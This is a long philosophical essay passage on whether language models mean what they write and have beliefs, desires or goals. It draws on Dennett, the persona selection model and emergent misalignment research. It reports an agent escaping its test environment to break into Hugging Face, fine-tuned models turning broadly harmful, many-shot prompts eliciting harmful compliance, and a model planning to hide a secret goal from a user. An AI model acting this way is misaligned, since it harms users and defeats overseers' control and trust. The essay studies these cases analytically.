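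The last step of the octopus argument has not held up as a prediction about language models. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless answers. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written far more about bears than two castaways would. Bender and Koller can reply that the reader still supplies the meaning, but then their argument depends on their definition of meaning and not on the octopus's failure. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, contrast that definition with a rival proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that meaning consists in how concepts relate to one another. A model could learn those relations from text alone.

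### Why it matters whether anyone meant it

When a person says "I value honesty", we take them to be telling us about themselves, and we believe them if we think they are sincere and know their own mind. If a chatbot produces the same sentence and nobody intends anything by it, there is no one to be sincere. We then learn nothing about the chatbot's values from the sentence, just as we learn nothing about anyone's diet from finding "I am a vegetarian" in a phrasebook.

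A model's sentence "I value honesty" might still be evidence of something in the way that smoke is evidence of fire, which the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning. If the post-training that makes a model produce this sentence also makes it produce fewer falsehoods, the sentence is a sign of that training. But somebody would have to measure how often the model misleads people to establish the connection. Lederman and Mahowald consider natural meaning as a general account of what models write, and can't find a good candidate for what the text would be evidence of.

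### Words that refer whoever produces them

Bender and Koller tie meaning closely to what a speaker intends. Many philosophers of language hold instead that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, a position called semantic externalism. Someone who knows only Shakespeare's name can ask who Shakespeare was, and the question is about the poet because the name reached them through a chain of speakers going back to him.

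Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism about reference to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Ants that happened to trace "Shakespeare" in the sand would not be referring to anybody, but a model's use of the name comes from people who were writing about the poet. They suggest that whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to our speech community. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history doesn't in general ground its reference, so the origin of a model's words isn't enough to show that they refer. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, answer Mandelkern and Linzen from the rival, internalist tradition.

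Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they have shown only that a chatbot's words can refer, not that it has goals. The word "honesty" in the chatbot's sentence would refer to honesty because of how the community uses the word, whatever was going on inside the chatbot. A liar's use of the word refers to honesty too. Some versions of externalism require more of the speaker. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) describes one, derived from the philosopher David Kaplan, on which a speaker must intend to repeat the word as others have used it. On that version, we would need to know that a model had intentions before we could conclude that its words referred.

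### Libraries and printing presses

One can therefore accept that a model's text is meaningful and deny that the model has any aims. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this idea bibliotechnism, and add that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A printed "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because an author once used the name to mean him. Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of meaning derivative, in contrast to the basic meaning of words that come directly from an agent.

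Unlike a printing press, a language model can write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism against this objection by starting with much simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be a meaningless fluke, like one that the wind had blown into the sand. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it. Its output "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

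Grammatical structure alone doesn't make a sentence meaningful, since swapping words for others of the same type can produce grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models carry over intelligibility from their training text. A model trained on text people can understand produces understandable text, but it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. So "I value honesty" can be a new and meaningful sentence without expressing any commitment of the model's.

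### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they defended. They told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the training data had called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the data or from any community's usage.

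In their other example, which is harder to explain away, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe it. Even the parts that the names refer to didn't exist until the model produced them.

On a standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for something. If GPT-4 can have intentions, the same theory applies to the name "Marion Starlight". A bibliotechnist has to explain the name through a human's intention instead, and Lederman and Mahowald object to all four candidates.

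| Whose intention | How it might give the name a reference | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who give feedback in training | They steer the model towards human goals | Models without this feedback could probably do the task well enough too |
| Developers | They intend the output to be meaningful, as the maker of a thermometer intends its numbers to be temperatures | The same model would produce equally meaningful names if its makers only wanted to measure how probable sentences are |
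| The user | They intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description | A random generator could have produced the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | The text means what a reader could come to know from it | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, the frog would be speaking English |

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them.

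The evidence seems fairly weak, because the objection about developers is less convincing than the others. A telescope's software can give a catalogue number to a star that nobody has noticed, and the number refers to that star because astronomers set up the system to label stars. It isn't obvious that the same software would name anything if someone had built it to generate wallpaper patterns. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy with a bibliotechnist who denies that the invented names refer.

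Even if the argument succeeds, it shows very little about values. It supports only an intention to use a certain name for a certain person because a user asked for a name. Lederman and Mahowald themselves point out that, on many philosophical views, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires. A model could have such modest intentions without caring about honesty or having any other lasting goal.

### Chatbots as make-believe

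Mallory goes further than the bibliotechnists and holds that chatbot output has no literal meaning. This seems to imply that everyone who reads it as meaningful is deluded, yet people often learn things from chatbots. Mallory responds that users are playing make-believe. The text is a prop, like a doll that children treat as a baby, and the speaker is a fictional character.

The main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that played a therapist called DOCTOR, largely by repeating what users typed and asking simple questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that such programs could cause delusions. Mallory doubts that she was deluded. If she had thought the machine was an intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. More likely,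 she was like someone who cries at a play while knowing that the characters aren't real.

We can also learn about the world through make-believe. We treat a pocket calculator's display as an answer to our question, although nobody meant anything by it, and we can rely on it because of how the calculator works. Similarly, "this chatbot values honesty" might be true in the fiction, just as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories. Whether we should trust the chatbot's output would depend on the model and its training data.

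This is a plausible account of many users, though not all, and Mallory accepts that people who argue with a bot on Twitter believing it is human are simply mistaken. It is less informative about the machine, since children can play the same game with a doll or a cat, even though only the cat has wants. Mallory applies the theory only to the chatbots of 2023 and allows that later systems might have intentions.

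### Whom the language of intentions helps

The dispute over such language became political in 2026. In July, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment during a test of its cybersecurity skills and broke into Hugging Face, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Headlines called the agent "rogue".

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, argues that "radical intentionalists" in the AI industry mislead policymakers. In his account, they treat intentions as the only explanation worth pursuing and describe AI systems as grown rather than built. He uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by asking what it believes and wants, and the design stance, in which we ask what its makers designed it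 to do. Salvaggio often uses the intentional stance himself and thinks the two work best together.

Salvaggio thinks this helps companies because it shifts accountability from the design of the machine to the machine itself, and encourages governments to regulate the product rather than the company. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the inquiries into the incident by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general. They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk building OpenAI's defence. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, extends the criticism to all talk of superintelligent entities escaping human control.

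This is a good reason for investigators to ask who set up the test and what access they allowed. But it isn't a reason to think the agent had no goal, since a description can serve a company's interests and still be true. Accountability doesn't depend on whether the agent had one. Dogs want things, and we still hold owners responsible when their dogs bite. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the agent hadn't gone rogue, because it did what it was asked to do and cheated to do it. On his account, the agent was still pursuing a goal, though not one of its own.

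### When the text does something

Salvaggio also criticises people who take the design stance too strictly and dismiss a model's output as meaningless. He points out that text that opens applications or runs code is an action in the world, whether or not there is any intent behind it. The comparison with make-believe works less well here. In one of Mallory's examples, the actor who plays Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana and nobody gets hurt, but if a chatbot's character decides to delete a file and the scaffolding runs the command, the file is gone.

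Tools also weaken the octopus argument, which is about learning from form alone. Bender and Koller gave a parallel example of a model that trains on Java programs but never sees what any of them does when it runs. They argued that we couldn't reasonably expect it to work out a program's output. Coding assistants now get rewards in training for code that passes its tests, which gives them much of what that model lacked.

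Suppose that the octopus had a second cable, which fired the catapult and carried back a signal about where the coconut landed. After enough shots it could learn to hit a target, and it could give A useful advice about the design. It still wouldn't know what a coconut looked like, but it would be odd to insist that its messages about range and angle were only form. Bender and Koller's defenders could answer that the signals from the catapult are just more symbols. But human eyes also send the brain nothing but signals, so they would have to explain why ours are different. (Writers who start from living things think that they can.)

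A system can have aims without meaning anything by its words. A cat, for example, has no language but can still want food. Even if everything a coding assistant wrote about itself were meaningless, it could still be trying to make the tests pass. Running commands is not enough to show that it has this aim, because a script that deletes old files every night also acts on the world, and nobody thinks the script wants the files gone.

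## The view that language models already have beliefs and desires

Some philosophers of mind think that a coding assistant may literally want its tests to pass. They usually take theories of belief and desire developed for people and animals and check whether AI systems satisfy them. The answer depends a good deal on the theory. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over what models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Models best satisfy interpretationism, which Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson both held. It requires only that beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well.

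### Predicting by belief and desire

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three stances we can take to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we rely on what a thing is made of and how such materials behave, as a cook does in knowing what happens to a pot on a hot burner. We take the design stance when we assume a thing will work as designed, as someone does in expecting an alarm clock to ring at seven because the dial is set to seven. We take the intentional stance when we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

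A coding assistant that has just read an error message about a date in the wrong format ought to believe that the program is misreading dates. Since its job is to make the tests pass, we can predict, without knowing anything about its weights, that it will open the function that reads dates. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

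A sceptic may reply that the assistant is only multiplying matrices. Dennett answers a similar objection about people, raised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the example, Martians know physics so well that they can predict the stock market particle by particle. Dennett argues that they would still miss something if they didn't see us as having beliefs and desires. A broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these movements have in common. Dennett calls this a real pattern, a phrase he reused as the title of *Real Patterns* (1991). The engineers who run a language model are in something like the Martians' position. They can calculate how likely each next word is, but they can't tell from the calculation that a dozen different edits are all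 attempts to fix the same bug.

Davidson started from speech. Suppose we meet someone whose language nobody has translated, and who says the same sentence whenever it rains. The speaker might believe that it is raining and be saying so, or might mistakenly believe that the sun is out and be saying that. We can't tell what the words mean without assuming something about what the speaker believes, so we have to settle both together. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025).

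On Davidson's view, if the best interpretation of everything a chatbot writes and does includes certain beliefs, no hidden fact could show that it lacks them. This conflicts with Bender and Koller's account, on which meaning depends on an intention that the text alone can't reveal.

### A character who plans a party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case on what they call language agents, programs that combine a language model with files in which the system records its observations, goals and plans in ordinary English. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character starts with a short biography that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program keeps a running record of what the character observes. The language model scores the entries for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for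 the day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens.

One character's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would connect these conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape. An interpretationist should therefore say that the character wanted to hold the party.

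They think many representational realists should agree. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires must have content that the world can match or fail to match, have causal powers, and interact roughly as common sense supposes. The sentences in the character's files have a clear meaning and affect what it does next, and it pursues its goals based on what it has recorded.

Some theories would still exclude the character. One holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a system without conscious experience has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who acts out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also separates desire from consciousness. It treats people's habit of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models as some evidence that the models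 have them, since we can understand these states in undemanding terms, but it recommends more caution about ascribing consciousness.

The realist's requirement is harder to meet than the English files make it look. A shopping list on a fridge has a meaning and affects what a family buys, but that doesn't give the fridge a desire for milk. The line about the party is more like a desire because the rest of the system uses it to choose what to do. We could check this by changing "party" to "book club" and leaving everything else alone. If the character then started asking people what they liked to read, the line would function much like a desire. But the goal would clearly not be the character's own, since somebody typed it in and could replace it in a few seconds.

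### What a network represents and whether it acts

A bare language model has no such files, so a realist has to look for beliefs and desires inside the network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) require models to have both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act.

Much of their evidence on representation comes from Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program for reading facts from a network's internal activity. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

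That result might show only that a probe can reconstruct the board from information that the model does not use. So the researchers changed the model's internal activity to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, which is good evidence that it had been using the representation.

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from different philosophical theories and conclude that language models satisfy all of them.

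| Condition on a representation | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | The probe could read the Othello board |
| It helps to cause behaviour | Changing the board inside the network changed the predicted moves |
| Reasoning with it follows familiar patterns | GPT-4 weighed an object's design, shape and use much as people do when deciding whether to call it a mop |
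| Its structure mirrors what it represents | After seeing numerical codes for red shades only, GPT-3 could work out codes for blue ones |
| A selective process gave it its function | Training favours weights that improve the model's predictions |

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that not all the evidence is favourable. Some researchers think Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its moves, and some models that have learned that A is B fail to infer that B is A. Even perfect representations would settle only whether models have beliefs, not whether they have desires. Othello-GPT learned to predict moves, and we have no reason to think it cares who wins, however well it represents the board.

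Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have dispositions to act. They don't think it matters much that a chatbot can only produce text, because a person whose whole life consisted of text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the recipient. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they break a job into parts, write out a plan and follow it, and try something else when a step fails.

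Goldstein and Levinstein point out, against this view, that the user supplies the agent's goal and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Neither seems a strong reason to deny that the agent has desires. An employee can want to finish a job that was the manager's idea, and someone who remembers nothing of yesterday can still want to eat. A more serious objection is that pre-training, post-training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all influence what the agent does, with no clear order of priority, so its apparent goals may not form a coherent set.

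They think instability may be the most serious problem. If slightly rewording a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, it is hard to see the model as steadily pursuing anything. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a different agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another was writing yesterday. Another is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. But "pleasing the user" has to be more than a name for whatever the model does. It would be informative if it predicted, for example, that the model would praise a bad essay when the user had written it and criticise the same essay when a rival had.

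### Thermostats and lecterns

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to too many artificial systems. The standard counterexample is a thermostat.

Dennett's own, more extreme example is a lectern, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it won't move, but we knew that already and chose the belief and desire to fit. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as having beliefs and desires, because taking the intentional stance towards it gives us no predictive power that we didn't have before.

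The thermostat is harder to exclude, because "it wants the room to be at 65 degrees" does predict when the boiler will come on. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different things it senses, and no single physiological mechanism covers all these cases and no others. Saying that the animal wants food unifies behaviour that would otherwise seem unrelated. The thermostat's behaviour already has a simple unifying explanation, which is that the switch closes whenever the temperature falls below 65 degrees.

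We can put a rough number on what a goal adds. Suppose that the best simpler description leaves $m$ equally likely actions, and that supposing the system has a certain goal narrows them to $k$. The gain in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, is

$$\text{gain} = \log_2 \frac{m}{k}$$

Dennett says that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. If there are 30 legal moves, assuming that a chess program wants to win gives us $\log_2(30/6)$, or about 2.3 bits, of information about each move. Over 40 moves that is about 93 bits, and the goal takes no longer to state. Assuming that a thermostat has a goal gives us no extra information, because the rule about the switch already determines its action.

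Attributing a goal to the coding assistant, such as getting the tests to pass, helps us predict what it will write, though how much it helps varies from job to job. We could instead say that the assistant writes whatever text is likely to come next, but we can't use that description to predict its output until we know which text is likely. The easiest way to work that out is often to ask what a competent programmer who wanted the tests to pass would do, which relies on the goal again.

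Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but very thin ones. The same device could regulate the water level in a tank if we connected it to one, so little about it makes its states concern heat in particular. If we added an eye that can recognise people shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel, it could do far fewer other jobs without changes to its insides, and we could credit it with more specific beliefs.

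Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, reaches a similar view from a more sceptical starting point. He warns against using the word "belief" loosely for simple chatbots, which can't check whether a pot is full of water. But he thinks less caution is needed as systems gain vision and the ability to act, for example by fetching web pages and running code. If belief and desire come in degrees like this, admitting that a thermostat has a trace of them does little harm.

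### Quasi-desires and what a realist still wants

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by introducing the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire for it, and quasi-beliefs are defined the same way. An interpretationist would call these real beliefs and desires, but Chalmers leaves open whether they are. Someone who wants to know whether a coding assistant will delete a failing test can therefore ask whether it has a quasi-desire for working software, without first settling what desires are.

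In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) quotes Chalmers's admission that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the apartment and a quasi-desire to move around it. Congdon finds the notion too thin to be very useful, since even ELIZA, the therapist program from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. He also points out that prompting a language model to play a villain instantly reverses its quasi-beliefs.

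The ease of attributing quasi-desires is a weak objection, since the term makes no claim about minds. The villain example is a bigger problem, because if any user could reverse a model's quasi-desire to be honest with one sentence, knowing about it would hardly help us predict how the model will behave next week. But some quasi-desires may be harder to reverse than others, and researchers can measure this. Congdon mentions a concern for animal welfare that seems to persist in Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

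Representational realists think that having beliefs requires both a reliable pattern in behaviour and a second pattern inside the head that roughly matches the first and produces it. Dennett distinguishes these two patterns. He thought the evidence for the first in human behaviour was overwhelming, and that some version of the second would probably turn out to exist. He reasoned that a finite brain can't store a separate response for every situation, so it must use some compact system of representation, and human language is our only model of one. Unlike the realists, he thought people would still have beliefs if this guess were wrong.

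Chalmers has also proposed a way to look for the inner pattern in AI systems. According to the news site The Decoder, he distinguishes between finding concepts in a model, such as "bridge", and finding attitudes, such as "I want to win". The experiment on Othello-GPT suggests what good evidence of a desire might look like. Researchers would find the state in a coding assistant that represents passing tests as the goal, and change it to represent making the program fast instead. If the assistant's plans, choice of tools and decision about when to stop all changed to suit the new goal, a realist would have strong grounds for calling the state a desire.

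Goldstein and Levinstein think realists will find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether language models have beliefs and desires, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals and much less behavioural evidence than they have about people. But mainly those who hold the model's weights have this access. If a company hasn't released the weights, outsiders have to judge the model by its behaviour.

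### A test case from July 2026

We can try this approach on a recent case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, defends talk of goals in such cases because it describes complicated behaviour briefly and yields testable predictions, even if we don't know what is happening inside the system.

Suppose OpenAI repeated the exercise but gave the agents an easier, permitted way to get the same score in the evaluation. If their goal was a high score, they should take the easier route and leave Hugging Face alone. If their goal was to get into other people's computers, the easier route should make little difference. New predictions like these matter more than how well a goal explains the original break-in, because a goal proposed after the event is easy to fit to the facts, as the lectern's was.

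In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, says that the model "was just doing what it was optimized to do". By itself, this lets us predict very little, because it would have sounded just as true if the agents had stayed where they were. We also need to know what the optimisation favoured, and Torr thought that somebody had specified the goals badly. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel controversially called the agents a "civilization", which may claim too much. That description adds something only if it lets us predict behaviour we would not expect from a group of agents with a shared goal, such as customs that last after the job is over.

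Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a system may predict its behaviour about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. This is awkward for developers trying to give an assistant good values. An assistant that wants to help its users and one that wants only to score well could behave identically in every test so far. An interpretationist can still say that they have different desires if they would act differently in some situation that hasn't come up yet. But the developers need to know which one they have before that situation arises, and they can't find out from their records of its behaviour. So they have a practical reason to look for the representations that realists care about, even if Dennett is right about what beliefs and desires are.

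## The view that the goals belong to a character the model plays

Several AI researchers think that if a coding assistant wants its tests to pass, that goal most plausibly belongs to a character the language model plays, much as Hamlet wants revenge while the actor playing him does not. On this view, developers who teach an assistant good values are shaping the character, and the network that plays it may have no values of its own to change.

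### From simulators to the Assistant

The text that language models learn from contains many contradictions because its authors disagree. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements, to test how a model handles these contradictions. A third of the encyclopedia's imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. The articles did not name their authors.

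A small language model trained on the encyclopedia kept the three types of author distinct. Of the new articles it wrote, 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a probe of the model's internal activity identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that activity to its average for the first type, the model produced that type's statements 89% of the time. It had learned to infer the type of author and continue as that author would. Andreas concluded that the model as a whole was clearly not an agent with something to communicate, since its beliefs changed from one article to the next, but that it could readily act like one.

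In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus made a broader version of the point in the essay *Simulators*, which compares a base model to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though they govern people who do. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start. A chatbot may say that it has picked one, but if we regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. So there may be no fact about which object it had in mind. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that developers had asked models to play the Assistant, a kind of AI that did not yet exist, and had told them very little about its inner life.

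### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic drew these ideas together in February 2026 under the name "persona selection model". They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, including real people, fictional people and AIs. Many versions of the Assistant are possible, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Post-training makes some versions more probable and others less so. A range of versions remains, and the conversation so far narrows it further. To predict what an AI assistant will do, we should ask what the Assistant, as the network models it, would do.

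This view allows the Assistant to differ from one conversation to another. If a user fills a long prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, it may agree to the next one too. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant agrees to everything. Post-training can also teach skills that no character in the training text had, such as the exact format for calling a software tool. The network also sometimes stops playing the Assistant. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer program.

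Marks and colleagues are willing to say that the Assistant has goals, but think it may be "fraught" to say the same of the network. A network that continues a story about two rivals for a job can write lines for either of them, so we can't infer from either rival's wishes what the network wants, if it wants anything. We can also use the Assistant's goals to make predictions. For example, if the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will probably not want its developers to retrain it to answer them.

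This view differs from Mallory's account of chatbots as make-believe, in which users supply the fiction. It holds that the network represents the character's goals and that these representations help determine what the network writes. If that is right, even a representational realist could accept that there are goals in the system, although they would be the character's.

### Training as evidence about a character

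Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence. If training rewards the response $y$ to the input $x$, it strengthens whichever characters would have given that response and weakens the others. For two possible characters, a saboteur $S$ and a conscientious helper $H$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid x,y)}{P(H \mid x,y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x,S)}{P(y \mid x,H)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(H)}$$

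Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is the helper and 1% that it is the saboteur. When a user asks for ordinary code, the helper leaves a security hole 2% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. One training example with a hole multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 25, which raises its probability from 1% to about 20%. A second example raises it to 86%. The network would then predict that the Assistant will act like a saboteur in other matters too, including ones unrelated to code.

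Now suppose that the user had asked for a security hole, to show to a class. Both characters would comply, say 90% of the time. The two likelihoods cancel, and the saboteur stays at 1%, although the network has trained on exactly the same code. (Developers exploit this in a technique called inoculation prompting.)

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues had already run an experiment much like this one in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

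*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, compared with about 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control groups. One set of models was trained on the same requests with secure answers. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second result is more telling, because it is hard to explain if insecure code simply damages a model, and the example of the helper and the saboteur would lead us to expect it.

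However, the second control was less clear-cut than it had looked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they put the questions in a classroom framing like the one in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, though GPT-4o barely showed the effect. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when they told it to format its answers as Python text.

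The persona selection model allows for an Assistant that turns malicious when asked to use a certain format, because context affects which version of the Assistant appears. But this behavior is not much like that of any character in a novel. Asking what kind of person would have written the training examples becomes less useful as such cases accumulate.

Other researchers have found the basic effect in many settings, but not in every model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When trained on the bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than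 200 billion weights. Three more showed it in one of two training runs. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists a much smaller coding model, with 32 billion weights, among those the original experiment affected most.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the task of writing insecure code before they became measurably misaligned. In the simplest version of the theory, a model learns to write insecure code by taking on the character of a saboteur. The skill and the misalignment should then appear together, so the delay is hard to explain. Perhaps the network first learns a narrow habit and only later changes its representation of the Assistant, but the persona selection model did not predict that order.

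### Predictions that could have failed

Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If we add a careless but well-meaning programmer to the invented example, training might strengthen that character most. This would help to explain why Betley's model misbehaved in only a minority of its answers, even though thousands of examples should have made a literal Bayesian almost certain that the character was a saboteur. But we could then have used the persona selection model to explain the opposite result too. If the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless, we could have said that training had mainly strengthened the careless programmer.

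Some other results are harder to explain this way. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. They also cite a model trained to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When the user said the year was 1984, the model behaved like the murderous Terminator from the first film.

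A better test came in September 2026, after the persona selection model was public. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained only on third-person stories about human characters, with no direct evidence about the Assistant. In some of the stories, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows whenever a certain trigger appeared, and the Assistant acquired the same habit. Weakened safety training is a possible explanation of emergent misalignment, but it cannot easily explain this result, because safety training doesn't suppress talk about crows. We should expect the result if the network models the Assistant as another helpful, friendly character.

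### Shared features and a secret goal

If the Assistant is a character, the network should represent it using the same internal representations it uses for other characters. Researchers look for this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. In one Claude model, a feature for inner conflict is active when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and also in stories about people who face one. In another, a feature for panic responds to both threats of shutdown and descriptions of panicking people.

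Wang and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pre-training and then looked for features that had become more active in the misaligned models. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was the one they called "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they turned it down in the misaligned models, the answers improved. Changing the representation changed the behaviour, which is the kind of evidence a realist wants. The result also suggests that the fine-tuning drew on a representation the model already had.

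OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that another feature, which the researchers link to the helpful Assistant, lost more activity in misaligned models than any other. Turning it back up brought the misalignment score below 1%. So misalignment may come partly from losing the Assistant character, as well as from gaining a new one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that the network's ability to model characters breaks down. Models trained on insecure code gave ratings that clustered towards the top of the scale, unlike ordinary models asked to play toxic characters. If that is the better description, imagining what a malicious person would do will be a poor way to predict how such models behave.

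The network can also take a goal from fiction. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning, including a reminder not to reveal its secret goal. They stopped just before naming the goal, and the model supplied "making paperclips". It then planned how to hide the goal and gave the user a pleasant, ordinary answer.

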